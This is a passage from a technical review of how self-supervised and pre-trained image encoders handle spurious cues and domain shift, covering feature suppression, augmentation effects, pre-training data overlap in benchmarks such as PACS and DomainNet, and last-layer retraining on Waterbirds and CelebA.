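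Several objects in an image don't by themselves cause the problem. Chen and colleagues also trained SimCLR on canvases with up to 16 digits of equal size and tested a linear head on single digits. Accuracy was 99.2% with eight non-overlapping digits, compared with 99.3% for supervised training and 18% for random features. Easier features don't always suppress harder ones either. Shi and colleagues found that BYOL kept information about a vehicle shown next to a much easier digit.

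One remedy is to add a second task that requires the features to retain information about the input. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* combines contrastive learning with such predictive tasks and reports large gains over earlier methods. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) notes that adding an image reconstruction task requires too much computation at the scale of models such as CLIP. It also links feature suppression to a weakness of CLIP, which gives unreasonably similar features to some images with different meanings.

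### The same BYOL recipe with and without colour changes

In the example with cows and camels, randomly changing the hue of each view reverses which encoder does better. The colour of one view then does not help identify which other view matches it, so an encoder that records only colour does no better than guessing among four candidates, and its expected loss is at least ln 4 = 1.39. The encoder that records the animal still has a loss of 0.82.

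BYOL doesn't compare different images, but random colour changes weaken its colour features too, because they make those features unpredictable from one view to the other.

The effect on a frozen encoder depends on its other features. As an invented example, suppose BYOL trained with cropping alone produces a ground-colour feature of size 1.0 and an animal-shape feature of size 0.8. Every cow in the source domain stands on grass and every camel on sand, so both features predict the label perfectly. A linear head initialised at zero learns a weight for each feature in proportion to that feature's size. For a cow on sand, shape contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 towards "cow" and colour contributes 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.00 towards "camel". The net score for "cow" is 0.64 − 1.00 = −0.36, so the classifier predicts "camel".

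Now suppose the same recipe also includes colour changes, which shrink the colour feature to 0.2. Its contribution falls to 0.04, the total becomes 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60, and the classifier correctly outputs "cow". The source labels and the method for training the head are unchanged.

Grass and sand also differ in texture, which colour changes don't affect. If the encoder has a ground-texture feature of size 0.9, that feature adds another 0.81 towards "camel". The total is 0.64 − 0.04 − 0.81 = −0.21, and the classifier is wrong again because the head now relies on texture instead of the colour cue that the augmentation removed.

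Colour changes can also obscure the core feature, such as hair colour in CelebA. Hamidieh and colleagues tested how well classifiers could tell groups of augmented faces apart. The error rate was 10.4% for groups of the same gender with different hair colours, and 3.7% for groups of different genders with the same hair colour. The augmentations obscured hair colour, which determines the label, more than gender, which is the misleading cue.

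Cropping can also strengthen a cue. In another ModelDiff comparison, Shah and colleagues used labelled images to train networks to recognise 17 kinds of animal, with and without random crops and mirroring. These augmentations raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% but also made the networks rely more on spider webs to recognise spiders. Laying a faint web over images raised confidence in "spider" by 11 points in networks trained with augmentation and by 1 point in those trained without it. Allowing smaller crops increased the effect, perhaps because a small crop of a spider photograph can show little besides the web. BYOL also uses random crops, but it trains without labels, so it has no "spider" label to associate with the web.

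### Correlations in the unlabelled images

An encoder trained without labels can also learn a misleading cue from correlations in its training images. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, using a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Each of the ten classes had its own type of image corruption, which appeared on 95% to 99.5% of its training images. The remaining training images and all the test images received a random type. The researchers trained encoders on the training images without labels, froze them, and fitted a linear head on the same images.

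| Method | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52.8% | 42.4% | 36.1% | 30.3% |
| Barlow Twins | 47.8% | 37.7% | 30.4% | 22.1% |
| SimCLR | 44.1% | 36.6% | 29.7% | 23.0% |
| SimSiam | 21.2% | 17.7% | 15.5% | 13.5% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply for every method as exceptions became rarer. The head and the encoder learned from the same biased images, so either or both could have caused the fall. The comparison has no result for unbiased data, so SimSiam's low scores may also reflect generally poor features.

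Two other measurements concern the encoder alone. During SimCLR training, the outputs for two views of an image became similar sooner when the image had the usual corruption for its class than when it was an exception. The encoder apparently learned the common combinations first, without seeing any labels. After training, the variation in its features was concentrated in fewer directions when the correlation was 99.5% than when it was 95%, which leaves less room for features other than the dominant ones.

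Zhu and colleagues used the difference in learning speed to reduce the bias. Their method tracks the similarity s between two views of each training image and draws the image with a probability proportional to

h(s) = max(0, s\* − γ(s − s\*))

where s\* is a threshold and γ sets how strongly the method favours slow images. With s\* = 0.6 and γ = 2, an image with similarity 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8 and one with similarity 0.8 gets a weight of 0.2. The method draws the slower image four times as often and doesn't need to know which cue is misleading.

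The gains were consistent but modest. SimCLR's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 48.0% when 95% of images followed the pattern, and from 23.0% to 24.2% when 99.5% did. On CelebA, recall for men rose from 37.2% to 38.9%. The method works by sampling exceptions to the pattern more often, which helps less when the data contain few of them.

Hamidieh and colleagues isolate the encoder's effect more clearly because they fitted their heads on balanced data. They also measured how well classifiers could use SimSiam's features to tell groups apart. On Waterbirds, the error rate was 44.9% for distinguishing different kinds of bird on the same background, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but only 9.4% for distinguishing different backgrounds with the same kind of bird. The error rate for different kinds of bird was 25.3% on the augmented images themselves, so the encoder seems to have lost much of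 the information about the bird that the images still contained.

The same measurement helps explain why their pruning method raised worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, pruning barely changed the error rate for telling birds apart, from 44.9% to 44.6%, but raised the error rate for backgrounds from 9.4% to 13.5%. On MetaShift, the error rate for the core feature fell from 28.6% to 27.3%, while the rate for the misleading cue rose from 21.4% to 27.3%. Pruning mostly weakened the misleading cue and did little to recover the core feature.

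Waterbirds and CelebA each have a known cue that researchers can test for. An encoder trained on a large unlabelled collection may have learned cues that nobody has identified, such as the signature of the hospital that prepared a tissue slide.

### Which of several equally good rules a network finds

If every waterbird in the source data is on water and every landbird is on land, a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background fit the labels equally well. Which rule a network learns depends on its architecture, training method and starting weights.

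Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested how much the starting weights matter. They used a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its usual background. They also used OfficeHome, training on product pictures and clip art and testing on ordinary photographs. All the pre-training used the same ImageNet images. The networks then continued training on the source labels, so the encoders were not frozen.

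Besides ordinary training, the study tested two diversification methods, D-BAT and DivDis. Both train several classifiers that fit the source labels but disagree on additional unlabelled images, in the hope that one will use the core feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and average accuracy for OfficeHome. The D-BAT column shows the accuracy of its second classifier, and the DivDis column shows that of the better of two classifiers. SwAV trains an encoder by grouping images into clusters, and MAE trains one to fill in hidden parts of an image.

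| Network and starting weights | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | OfficeHome, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, random | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% |
| Convolutional, SwAV | 7.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% | 20.6% |
| Convolutional, SimCLRv2 | 9.2% | 15.4% | 22.5% | 43.9% |
| Convolutional, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% |
| Convolutional, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% |
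| Transformer, random | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.1% |
| Transformer, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% |
| Transformer, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% |
| Transformer, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% |

Benoit and colleagues report that, for diversification methods, choosing the second-best network instead of the best can lower accuracy by up to 20 points. With DivDis on Waterbirds, a network pre-trained on ImageNet labels reached 70.5% and one pre-trained with MoCo-v2 reached 49.4%, a gap of 21 points. With ordinary training on the same dataset, the best and second-best networks were only 2.5 points apart. Some of the gaps are between networks that differ in architecture as well as pre-training.

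SwAV, SimCLRv2 and MoCo-v2 provide a cleaner comparison because they used the same convolutional architecture and unlabelled images. With ordinary training on Waterbirds, MoCo-v2 led the other two by at least 26 points, while SwAV and SimCLRv2 did about as badly as training from scratch. On OfficeHome, SimCLRv2 beat MoCo-v2 by 19 points. If one of these encoders had more robust features overall, it should have led on both datasets. The reversal fits better with the idea that each method favours different cues, although the methods may also differ in how well they suit the two tasks.

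All the pre-trained networks beat training from scratch on OfficeHome, where the style of the images changes. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue, several brought no benefit under ordinary training. This is roughly the division that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, although MoCo-v2 and the networks pre-trained with labels did help on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds training set also had no images that break the link between bird and background, so the shift involves unfamiliar combinations as well as a misleading cue.

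Benoit and colleagues also tested whether networks without pre-training learn a consistent rule or behave almost at random on new images. They trained two new networks, starting from different random weights, on labels predicted by a diversification method, and measured how often the two agreed on unseen Waterbirds images. Agreement was 0.84 for the true labels and 0.55 for random ones.

For labels from DivDis, ImageNet pre-training lowered agreement slightly, from 0.91 to 0.86, but raised worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 81.3%. The network trained from scratch had learned a rule that other networks could learn reliably, but it was the wrong rule for recognising birds. Pre-training led to a different rule that was about as consistent and much more accurate.

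### When a new cue is a gain

Replacing one misleading cue with another can still help if the new cue affects the classifier less or rarely points to the wrong label in the target domain. In Lesort's *Continual Feature Selection* (2022), pre-training largely removed a cue without an obvious replacement. Lesort divided CIFAR-10 into two classes and added a small coloured square to every training image, with one colour per class. A network trained on these images was almost perfect when test images had the squares and close to chance when they didn't. Starting from a model pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a related collection of photographs, largely solved the problem.

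Salman and colleagues' planted square had the opposite effect, but the two results are compatible. Their network learned from its pre-training images to treat the square as a sign of a dog, whereas nothing in CIFAR-100 trained Lesort's network to rely on a coloured patch of four pixels. Pre-training may therefore weaken cues that were irrelevant in the pre-training data and strengthen those that were useful there.

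Multiplying a cue's effect by the share of target images in which it points to the wrong label gives a rough estimate of the harm it does. In Shah and colleagues' tests, a yellow patch raised confidence in "landbird" by 12 points in networks trained from scratch, and a face raised it by up to 4 points in pre-trained ones. If, to use invented shares, 10% of the waterbird photographs in one target domain contain something yellow and 5% contain a face, the average push towards the wrong answer is 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 points for training from scratch and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 for pre-training. In photographs from a crowded bird park, the shares might be 5% and 60%, which would give 0.6 and 2.4 points. Pre-training would then do more harm than training from scratch, as far as these two cues are concerned.

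To distinguish a real gain from a swap of one misleading cue for another, a study has to look for cues in both networks without deciding in advance which ones matter. If it tests only the cue that a benchmark was built around, it will miss any replacement, and the result will look like a pure gain. It also has to measure how much each cue affects both networks and how often the cue misleads in the target domain. For a frozen encoder trained without labels, the comparison also needs a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch, both using the same labels.

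Each study described here does part of this. Shah and colleagues searched for unknown cues and measured their effects, but only in fine-tuned networks pre-trained with labels, and they didn't count how often the cues mislead in a new domain. Hamidieh and colleagues studied frozen label-free encoders but tested one known cue per dataset. The images that Cazenavette and colleagues generated in 2025 can reveal cues that nobody chose in advance, but their comparison of frozen encoders did not include a network trained from scratch.

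ModelDiff could be applied to a frozen BYOL encoder with far less computation than the original study used, because only the head, not the whole network, would need retraining on each random half of the labelled images. The networks trained from scratch would still take a lot of computation, but fewer of them might be enough. When Shah and colleagues used 5,000 networks instead of 50,000, the resulting lists of weights had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 to the originals.

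## The view that the gains come from overlap with the pre-training data

Researchers use benchmarks such as PACS and OfficeHome to measure how well a model transfers to a domain it has never seen. Most researchers start from an encoder pre-trained with ImageNet labels, a practice that began with the first PACS baseline. If ImageNet already contains photographs much like those in the target domain, the encoder has in effect seen that domain before, and the source data may contribute little to a high score. Yu and colleagues call this a leak of test information. In 2023, they recommended starting from self-supervised or random weights instead when comparing methods.

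Later experiments partly support this view. When researchers removed drawings and paintings from the pre-training images, accuracy on such pictures fell by more than half. But pre-training can also make a model more robust on a task that has little in common with the pre-training images.

### When a frozen encoder beats a fine-tuned one

Fine-tuning makes more use of the source labels than linear probing does, so it should normally perform better when there are enough labelled images. Yu and colleagues argue that if the probe does just as well, the model's success on the target domain comes mostly from pre-training.

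They ran this test with a 50-layer convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet labels. For each benchmark, they trained the network on some domains and tested it on a domain left out of training. Three of the benchmarks contain only photographs. VLCS combines four older photo collections, NICO++ shows 60 classes in settings such as grass, water and dim light, and Terra Incognita has wildlife pictures from four camera locations.

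| Benchmark | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| VLCS | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| NICO++ | 74.1% | 76.1% |
| PACS | 67.3% | 85.3% |
| Terra Incognita | 37.6% | 48.1% |
| DomainNet | 32.6% | 41.5% |

The PACS average combines very different results across image types. On photographs the probe reached 97.7% and fine-tuning 97.4%, but the probe trailed by 14 points on paintings, 27 on cartoons and 31 on sketches. On DomainNet, too, the probe beat fine-tuning only on photographs.

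To check whether similarity to ImageNet explains the pattern, Yu and colleagues measured how far each domain of PACS and OfficeHome is from ImageNet. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the mean and covariance of a standard network's features on two sets of images. They then compared this distance with the probe's relative lead, (probe − fine-tuning) / fine-tuning. PACS photographs have a distance of 104 and a lead of 0.4%, while sketches have a distance of 210 and a lead of −40.5%. Across all eight domains, the rank correlation between distance and lead, calculated from the published figures, is −0.95.

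The relationship is strong, but Terra Incognita doesn't fit it well. Yu and colleagues class its photographs as similar to ImageNet, yet fine-tuning scored 10.5 points higher there. *FixCLR* (2025), a study of learning from partly labelled data, instead lists Terra Incognita among the datasets that look less like ImageNet, and reports that pre-training helps on these too. It also calls for a way to measure the leak. A distance between whole datasets measures it only roughly. For example, PACS photographs come out further from ImageNet than OfficeHome's clip art does, probably because PACS has only seven classes.

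A probe may also outperform fine-tuning because fine-tuning can damage good features, as Kumar and colleagues showed. This could happen even if the encoder never saw anything like the target domain. The result would therefore show that adapting the encoder to the source images didn't help, but not where the encoder's advantage came from.

### The same test without ImageNet labels

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with self-supervised encoders. These are the average results on OfficeHome.

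| Pre-training | Architecture | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | Convolutional | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| MoCo | Convolutional | 29.4% | 52.2% |
| MoCo-v2 | Convolutional | 43.4% | 57.3% |
| SimCLR | Convolutional | 11.8% | 34.2% |
| SimCLR-v2 | Convolutional | 7.5% | 53.8% |
| ImageNet labels | Transformer | 74.1% | 73.5% |
| MoCo-v3 | Transformer | 61.0% | 68.0% |

Fine-tuning beat the probe for every self-supervised encoder, and Yu and colleagues conclude that such encoders leak less. But self-supervised training on ImageNet uses the same images as supervised training, just without the labels. If similarity between images were enough to cause the leak, the MoCo encoders should have shown the same pattern as the label-trained ones. The leak, as this test measures it, therefore seems to depend on the ImageNet labels, which include many everyday objects of the kind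 used as classes in OfficeHome.

The lowest probe scores need checking. A probe on SimCLR-v2 features reached only 7.5% on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, so guessing gives 1.5%. On PACS photographs, which have seven classes, it reached 32.5%, while fine-tuning from the same weights reached 89.7%. It would be surprising if the features were that poor, since a linear probe on SimCLR reached 67.9% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes in Grill and colleagues' experiments.

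The SimCLR scores probably reflect how the head was trained more than the features. According to the appendix, Yu and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on held-out source images, from learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³·⁵. They mention a higher range only for training from scratch. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so even at the highest rate, decayed along a cosine curve over 5,000 steps, a weight can move by about 0.8 at most. That may be far too little if an encoder's features are small numbers, though plenty if they are large. Confirming this explanation would require a probe with higher learning rates or rescaled features.

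An undertrained probe loses to fine-tuning whether or not there is leakage from the pre-training data. MoCo-v3 gives the most trustworthy comparison because its probes clearly worked. They reached 69.4% on PACS, against 69.5% for the label-trained transformer, and 76.1% on VLCS, against 73.0%. The frozen MoCo-v3 encoder fell well behind the label-trained one only on OfficeHome, by 13 points. Fine-tuning still beat the MoCo-v3 probe on all three benchmarks, so the reversal doesn't rest on the SimCLR results alone.

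### Training from scratch on DomainNet and NICO++

Training from scratch removes any leak from the pre-training data, but of these benchmarks only DomainNet and NICO++ have enough images for it. Yu and colleagues trained the 50-layer network from random weights for 60,000 steps. They fine-tuned the MoCo-v2 version for 15,000 steps on DomainNet and 10,000 on NICO++.

| Target domain | From scratch | MoCo-v2, fine-tuned | MoCo-v2, frozen |
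|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, photographs | 42.9% | 54.8% | 33.6% |
| DomainNet, paintings | 37.2% | 46.5% | 28.4% |
| DomainNet, sketches | 40.8% | 46.6% | 18.4% |
| DomainNet, infographics | 12.5% | 17.5% | 7.3% |
| DomainNet, clip art | 53.6% | 57.8% | 16.7% |
| DomainNet, quick doodles | 12.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |
| DomainNet, average | 33.3% | 39.3% | 17.5% |
| NICO++, average | 49.1% | 71.1% | 58.0% |

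Fine-tuning from MoCo-v2 gained most on photographs, the main content of ImageNet, and nothing on quick doodles. The overlap view predicts this pattern, which here appears with an encoder pre-trained without labels. The 22-point gain on NICO++ also fits, but another likely cause is that NICO++ has less than a sixth as many images as DomainNet, so a network trained from scratch has less to learn from. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, raised the from-scratch result on NICO++ to 58.8%.

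When frozen, the encoder scored lower than a network trained from scratch on every style in DomainNet. On NICO++ it beat ordinary training from scratch by 8.9 points, but that lead disappears when training from scratch uses Mixup. The frozen scores may be too low for the same reason as the other probes' scores. The frozen DomainNet scores also come from a separate experiment, in which the fine-tuned network averaged 40.4% instead of 39.3%.

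Yu and colleagues also ranked ten training methods from each kind of starting weights. The ranking from weights trained on ImageNet labels had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking from scratch, compared with 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3. They take this as further evidence that self-supervised weights leak less, although with ten methods the difference could easily be chance. They also studied the leak from choosing a model's settings by its accuracy on the target domain. This added at most 1.3 points, and less when one choice had to serve several target domains.

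### Test images that pre-training has already mastered

An encoder may be pre-trained on images like the target and still learn little from them. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested whether having such images in the pre-training data matters more than how well the model learned from them, using a version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned web images.

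For each target image, they measured two things before any fine-tuning. The similarity score is the cosine between the image's features and those of its nearest neighbour in the pre-training data. The alignment score is the cosine between the image's features and CLIP's features for a caption naming the correct class, such as "a photo of a dog":

alignment = f(image) · g(caption) / (‖f(image)‖ ‖g(caption)‖)

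After fine-tuning on the source domains, alignment predicted accuracy far better than similarity did. Accuracy was close to zero for some poorly aligned images and nearly perfect for well-aligned ones. Similarity had only a modest effect, even though some target images had exact duplicates in the pre-training data. On PACS, splitting the images by similarity gave two groups with accuracies of 97.2% and 95.6%.

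Teterwak and colleagues then used alignment to divide five benchmarks (the six above except NICO++). They discarded images scoring below 0.15, because too many were mislabelled, and those scoring above 0.40, because they often contained the class name as text. They classed the remaining images as well aligned if they scored 0.21 or above. They trained all models on the undivided source data.

| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
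|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Trained on the target domain as well | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood and MIRO both keep the fine-tuned network close to the original CLIP. On well-aligned images from PACS and OfficeHome, the best methods beat a model trained on the target domain. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit what CLIP learned in pre-training and learn few new general features from the source data.

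But the split measures difficulty as well as pre-training. An image scores low if CLIP does not connect it with its correct label, which may happen because the object is small or surrounded by clutter. Even the model trained on the target domain dropped by 15 points on the poorly aligned images. Terra Incognita accounts for much of the remaining gap. Without it, CLIPood trails the target-trained model by 0.4 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 points on poorly aligned ones.

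The source data also helped on the difficult images. On the poorly aligned part of PACS, CLIPood corrected 62 of CLIP's 160 mistakes and introduced 15 new ones. On the well-aligned part, it corrected 70 mistakes and introduced 179. Fine-tuning was thus more useful on the images that pre-training had left poorly aligned.

Teterwak and colleagues also trained a network from scratch and reached 28.0% on average, which they cite as evidence that the methods depend on pre-training. Their figure for DomainNet was 7.6%. Yu and colleagues had reached 33.3% with the same architecture but longer training and higher learning rates, so the lower figure probably understates what training from scratch can do.

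One check fine-tuned the self-supervised DINOv2 in place of CLIP but kept the CLIP-based split of OfficeHome. DINOv2 reached 87.4% on the well-aligned part and 58.9% on the other, much like CLIP. The two models may share gaps in their web data, or the second part may be harder for any model. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses DINOv2 as an encoder less likely to introduce data leakage. But training without labels doesn't remove overlap between training and test images. *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning* (2025) notes that DINOv2's developers selected web images for their similarity to ImageNet.

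### More images or more varied ones

If overlap fully explained the gains, pre-training on animals should prepare a network for wildlife pictures better than pre-training on furniture and tools. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They pre-trained many networks with labels, fine-tuned them on 130,000 wildlife-camera pictures of 182 classes, and tested them at new camera locations. They measured effective robustness using a score that gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

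Networks pre-trained on ImageNet's 600 object classes were as robust as those pre-trained on its 400 animal classes, and both were much more robust than networks trained from scratch. The animal networks scored only slightly higher overall. Images containing both animals and objects can't explain much of this, since they made up 1.1% of a sample checked by experts.

The number of images mattered more. Pre-training on 5,000 images did not help, but 25,000 clearly did, and larger sets helped more. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, using four times as many classes worked no better than using four times as many images per class. Fewer, broader labels reduced robustness, but pre-training with even five broad classes was better than no pre-training. Computer-generated fractals also helped, though less than photographs.

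These results show that pre-training can help even when its data contain nothing like the task's own classes. Content may still matter for other shifts, because this one was from one set of photographs to another. Ramanujan and colleagues also tested pairs of DomainNet styles, and for most pairs ImageNet pre-training did not increase effective robustness. The clearest exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches, where merging ImageNet's labels into 232 broader classes removed the benefit, although it had reduced the benefit only slightly on the wildlife pictures.

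This need not conflict with the gain that Yu and colleagues found on DomainNet, because the two studies measure different things. If pre-training raises source and target accuracy together along the usual line, effective robustness stays the same.

### Coverage as a form of robustness

It makes no difference to someone classifying drawings whether an encoder generalises from photographs or has already seen millions of drawings. Pre-training on broad data is a legitimate way to make a model robust in use, even though it spoils a benchmark meant to test generalisation. Yu and colleagues accept this and recommend weights with little leakage for comparing methods, and the strongest available weights when the goal is only to do well on the target.

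*DINOv3* (2025) reports results for frozen encoders with linear heads trained on ImageNet. Its encoder scored 10 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet-R, 6 points higher on ImageNet Sketch and 13 points higher on ObjectNet, a dataset of household objects in unusual positions. Better features and wider coverage in the pre-training data could both have contributed.

The distinction matters in practice when the target domain is rare on the web. If a model scores well on sketches because its pre-training data contained sketches, a hospital can infer little from that score about how the model will perform on tissue slides from a new scanner. Teterwak and colleagues similarly argue that even better pre-training will always leave some specialised domains uncovered.

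### What remains when pre-training leaves the target out

The most direct test is to remove the target domain from the pre-training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) did this for renditions, which include drawings, paintings and clip art. Earlier work had removed near-duplicates of the test images from CLIP's training data, but not other images in the same style. CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

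Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that recognise photographs and renditions. They then collected 57 million photographs and trained CLIP from random weights on this set and on others of the same size.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
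| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP trained without renditions kept 45% of the accuracy on renditions that it had when trained on random web images. The true share may be a little lower, because the filter was 98% precise and could have let through about a million unsuitable images. The ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so adding more photographs alone did not close the gap.

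Accuracy falls less when the training data leaves out one style but keeps others. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on similar amounts of data with different mixtures of styles. Accuracy on sketches was 19.5% after training almost entirely on photographs, 30.1% after adding every DomainNet style except sketches, and 44.3% when the training data included sketches of the tested classes. Adding the other styles thus produced about two-fifths of the improvement from 19.5% to 44.3%. Networks trained with class labels instead of captions also benefited from a wider mix of styles.

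Quick doodles were an exception. A model trained on doodles of some classes had 50.7% accuracy on doodles of those classes and 1.7% on doodles of the rest, even though it had seen the other classes in different styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the internal features the network used for doodles overlapped less with those it used for other styles, so training on photographs of dogs did little to help it recognise doodles of dogs.

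CLIP learns from captions, so neither experiment directly tests encoders trained on images alone. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result for other training methods, citing evidence that robustness depends mainly on the data. The MoCo-v2 results on DomainNet offer a rough check, because ImageNet contains few renditions. Using classifiers, Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that about 1.2% of its images are renditions and another 9.6% are ambiguous. After pre-training on ImageNet without labels, fine-tuning still beat training from scratch by 5.8 points on sketches and 4.2 on clip art.

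Pre-training only on the source images rules out any overlap with outside data. Shi and colleagues pre-trained BYOL encoders this way. When the head was also trained on source data, these encoders did not clearly outperform supervised ones on the original tissue slides and satellite images.

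## Whether the fault lies in the features or in the head

A classifier can call a cow on sand a camel even though its frozen features record the animal's shape, because the head gives more weight to the ground. Researchers disagree about whether such features count as robust. The argument that they do is that another head on the same encoder would classify the cow correctly, and the head bias that Shi and colleagues measured shows how large the gap between two heads can be. But someone who has only the biased source labels can't train that head, so for them the classifier still fails.

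*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* attributes the problem to how the head weights the features, not to the features themselves. Later work found that this holds in some cases, but that in others no head could fix the problem.

### Why a head prefers the misleading feature

Suppose half the source photographs show cows on grass and half show camels on sand. The label is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. A frozen encoder outputs two features, shape and ground, and each equals the label plus its own independent noise. The noise variance is 0.4 for shape, because the animals are often partly hidden, and 0.1 for ground.

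A head with weights a on shape and b on ground has the lowest mean squared error on the source when

1.4a + b = 1 and a + 1.1b = 1.

The solution is a = 0.185 and b = 0.741. The ground feature gets four times the weight of the shape feature because its noise has a quarter of the variance. For a cow on sand, the ground feature averages −1, so the average score is 0.185 − 0.741 = −0.556, and so the head predicts "camel". If the noise is Gaussian, this head gets 99.98% of source images right but only 1.7% of cows on sand.

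Fitting the head on balanced data, with equal numbers of cows and camels on each kind of ground, removes the ground's correlation with the label and with the shape. The equations become 1.4a = 1 and 1.1b = 0, so the head puts a weight of 0.714 on shape and none on ground. It correctly classifies 94.3% of cows on sand and 94.3% of the original source images, so its source accuracy is somewhat lower than before.

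A difference in scale can make the head rely on the wrong feature even without noise, as in the earlier example with a digit and a vehicle. If shape is exactly ±1 and ground ±3, every head with a + 3b = 1 fits the source labels perfectly. These include (1, 0), which uses only shape, and (0.1, 0.3), which training tends to produce because its weights are smaller. One correctly labelled photograph of a cow on sand adds the condition a − 3b = 1, and only (1, 0) satisfies both.

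Real encoders have thousands of features, so a handful of balanced photographs can't determine all the weights, but a few hundred can help a lot.

### Retraining the last layer

The method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* applies this idea to whole networks.

1. Train the network on the source labels in the usual way, with no correction for the misleading cue. For Waterbirds and CelebA, this means fine-tuning a 50-layer network pre-trained with ImageNet labels.
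2. Throw away the head and freeze the encoder.
3. Take held-out images with known groups, keep all images from the smallest group, and draw equally many from each of the others. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so the balanced set has 532.
4. Fit a new linear head on these images, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
5. Repeat with ten random balanced sets and average the heads.

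Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by the group sizes in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. As in the cow example, the old head was better on images that follow the usual pattern.

Further experiments tested whether the encoder represents the bird. A network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the normal test images. The same network reached 94% when the test backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. It had learned to recognise the birds, but a conflicting background often changed its prediction.

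These networks started from ImageNet weights, which may already have contained the bird features. The researchers therefore trained small networks from scratch on pairs of images, with an easy digit as the misleading cue. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks' own heads got at least one group entirely wrong. Heads fitted on balanced data still recovered the core feature well when it was another digit or an item of clothing. When it was a vehicle, they did so only if the networks' training data included some pairs in which the digit did not predict the label. The vehicle result agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding for supervised encoders on MNIST-CIFAR.

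Retraining the head helps less with texture. On images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, an ImageNet network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its head on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Much of the preference for texture therefore lay in the encoder. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined head retraining on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but that the classifier can still be misled by spurious cues.

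### How much the encoder matters

When the head is trained on balanced data, worst-group accuracy measures the quality of the encoder's features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses this measure to compare training methods, architectures and kinds of pre-training.

The training method made little difference to the quality of the features. Group DRO, which trains a whole network to reduce the loss on its worst group, reached 90.7% on Waterbirds, against 68.9% for ordinary training. Retraining both heads brought Group DRO to 89.9% and ordinary training to 91.1%, so Group DRO's original advantage came mostly from a better head.

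Architecture and pre-training mattered more than the training method. A large convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet-22k reached worst-group accuracies of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with a retrained head. On Waterbirds, CelebA and FMoW, networks with higher average accuracy before retraining also had higher worst-group accuracy after it.

Another experiment compared five starts for the 50-layer network: random weights, ImageNet labels, DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Each encoder was then trained on the source labels rather than kept frozen, and the heads were retrained. The random start was far behind on Waterbirds and FMoW, and somewhat behind on CelebA. ImageNet labels gave the best results, with the three self-supervised methods close behind. So pre-training improved the features themselves, but doing it without labels brought no extra benefit.

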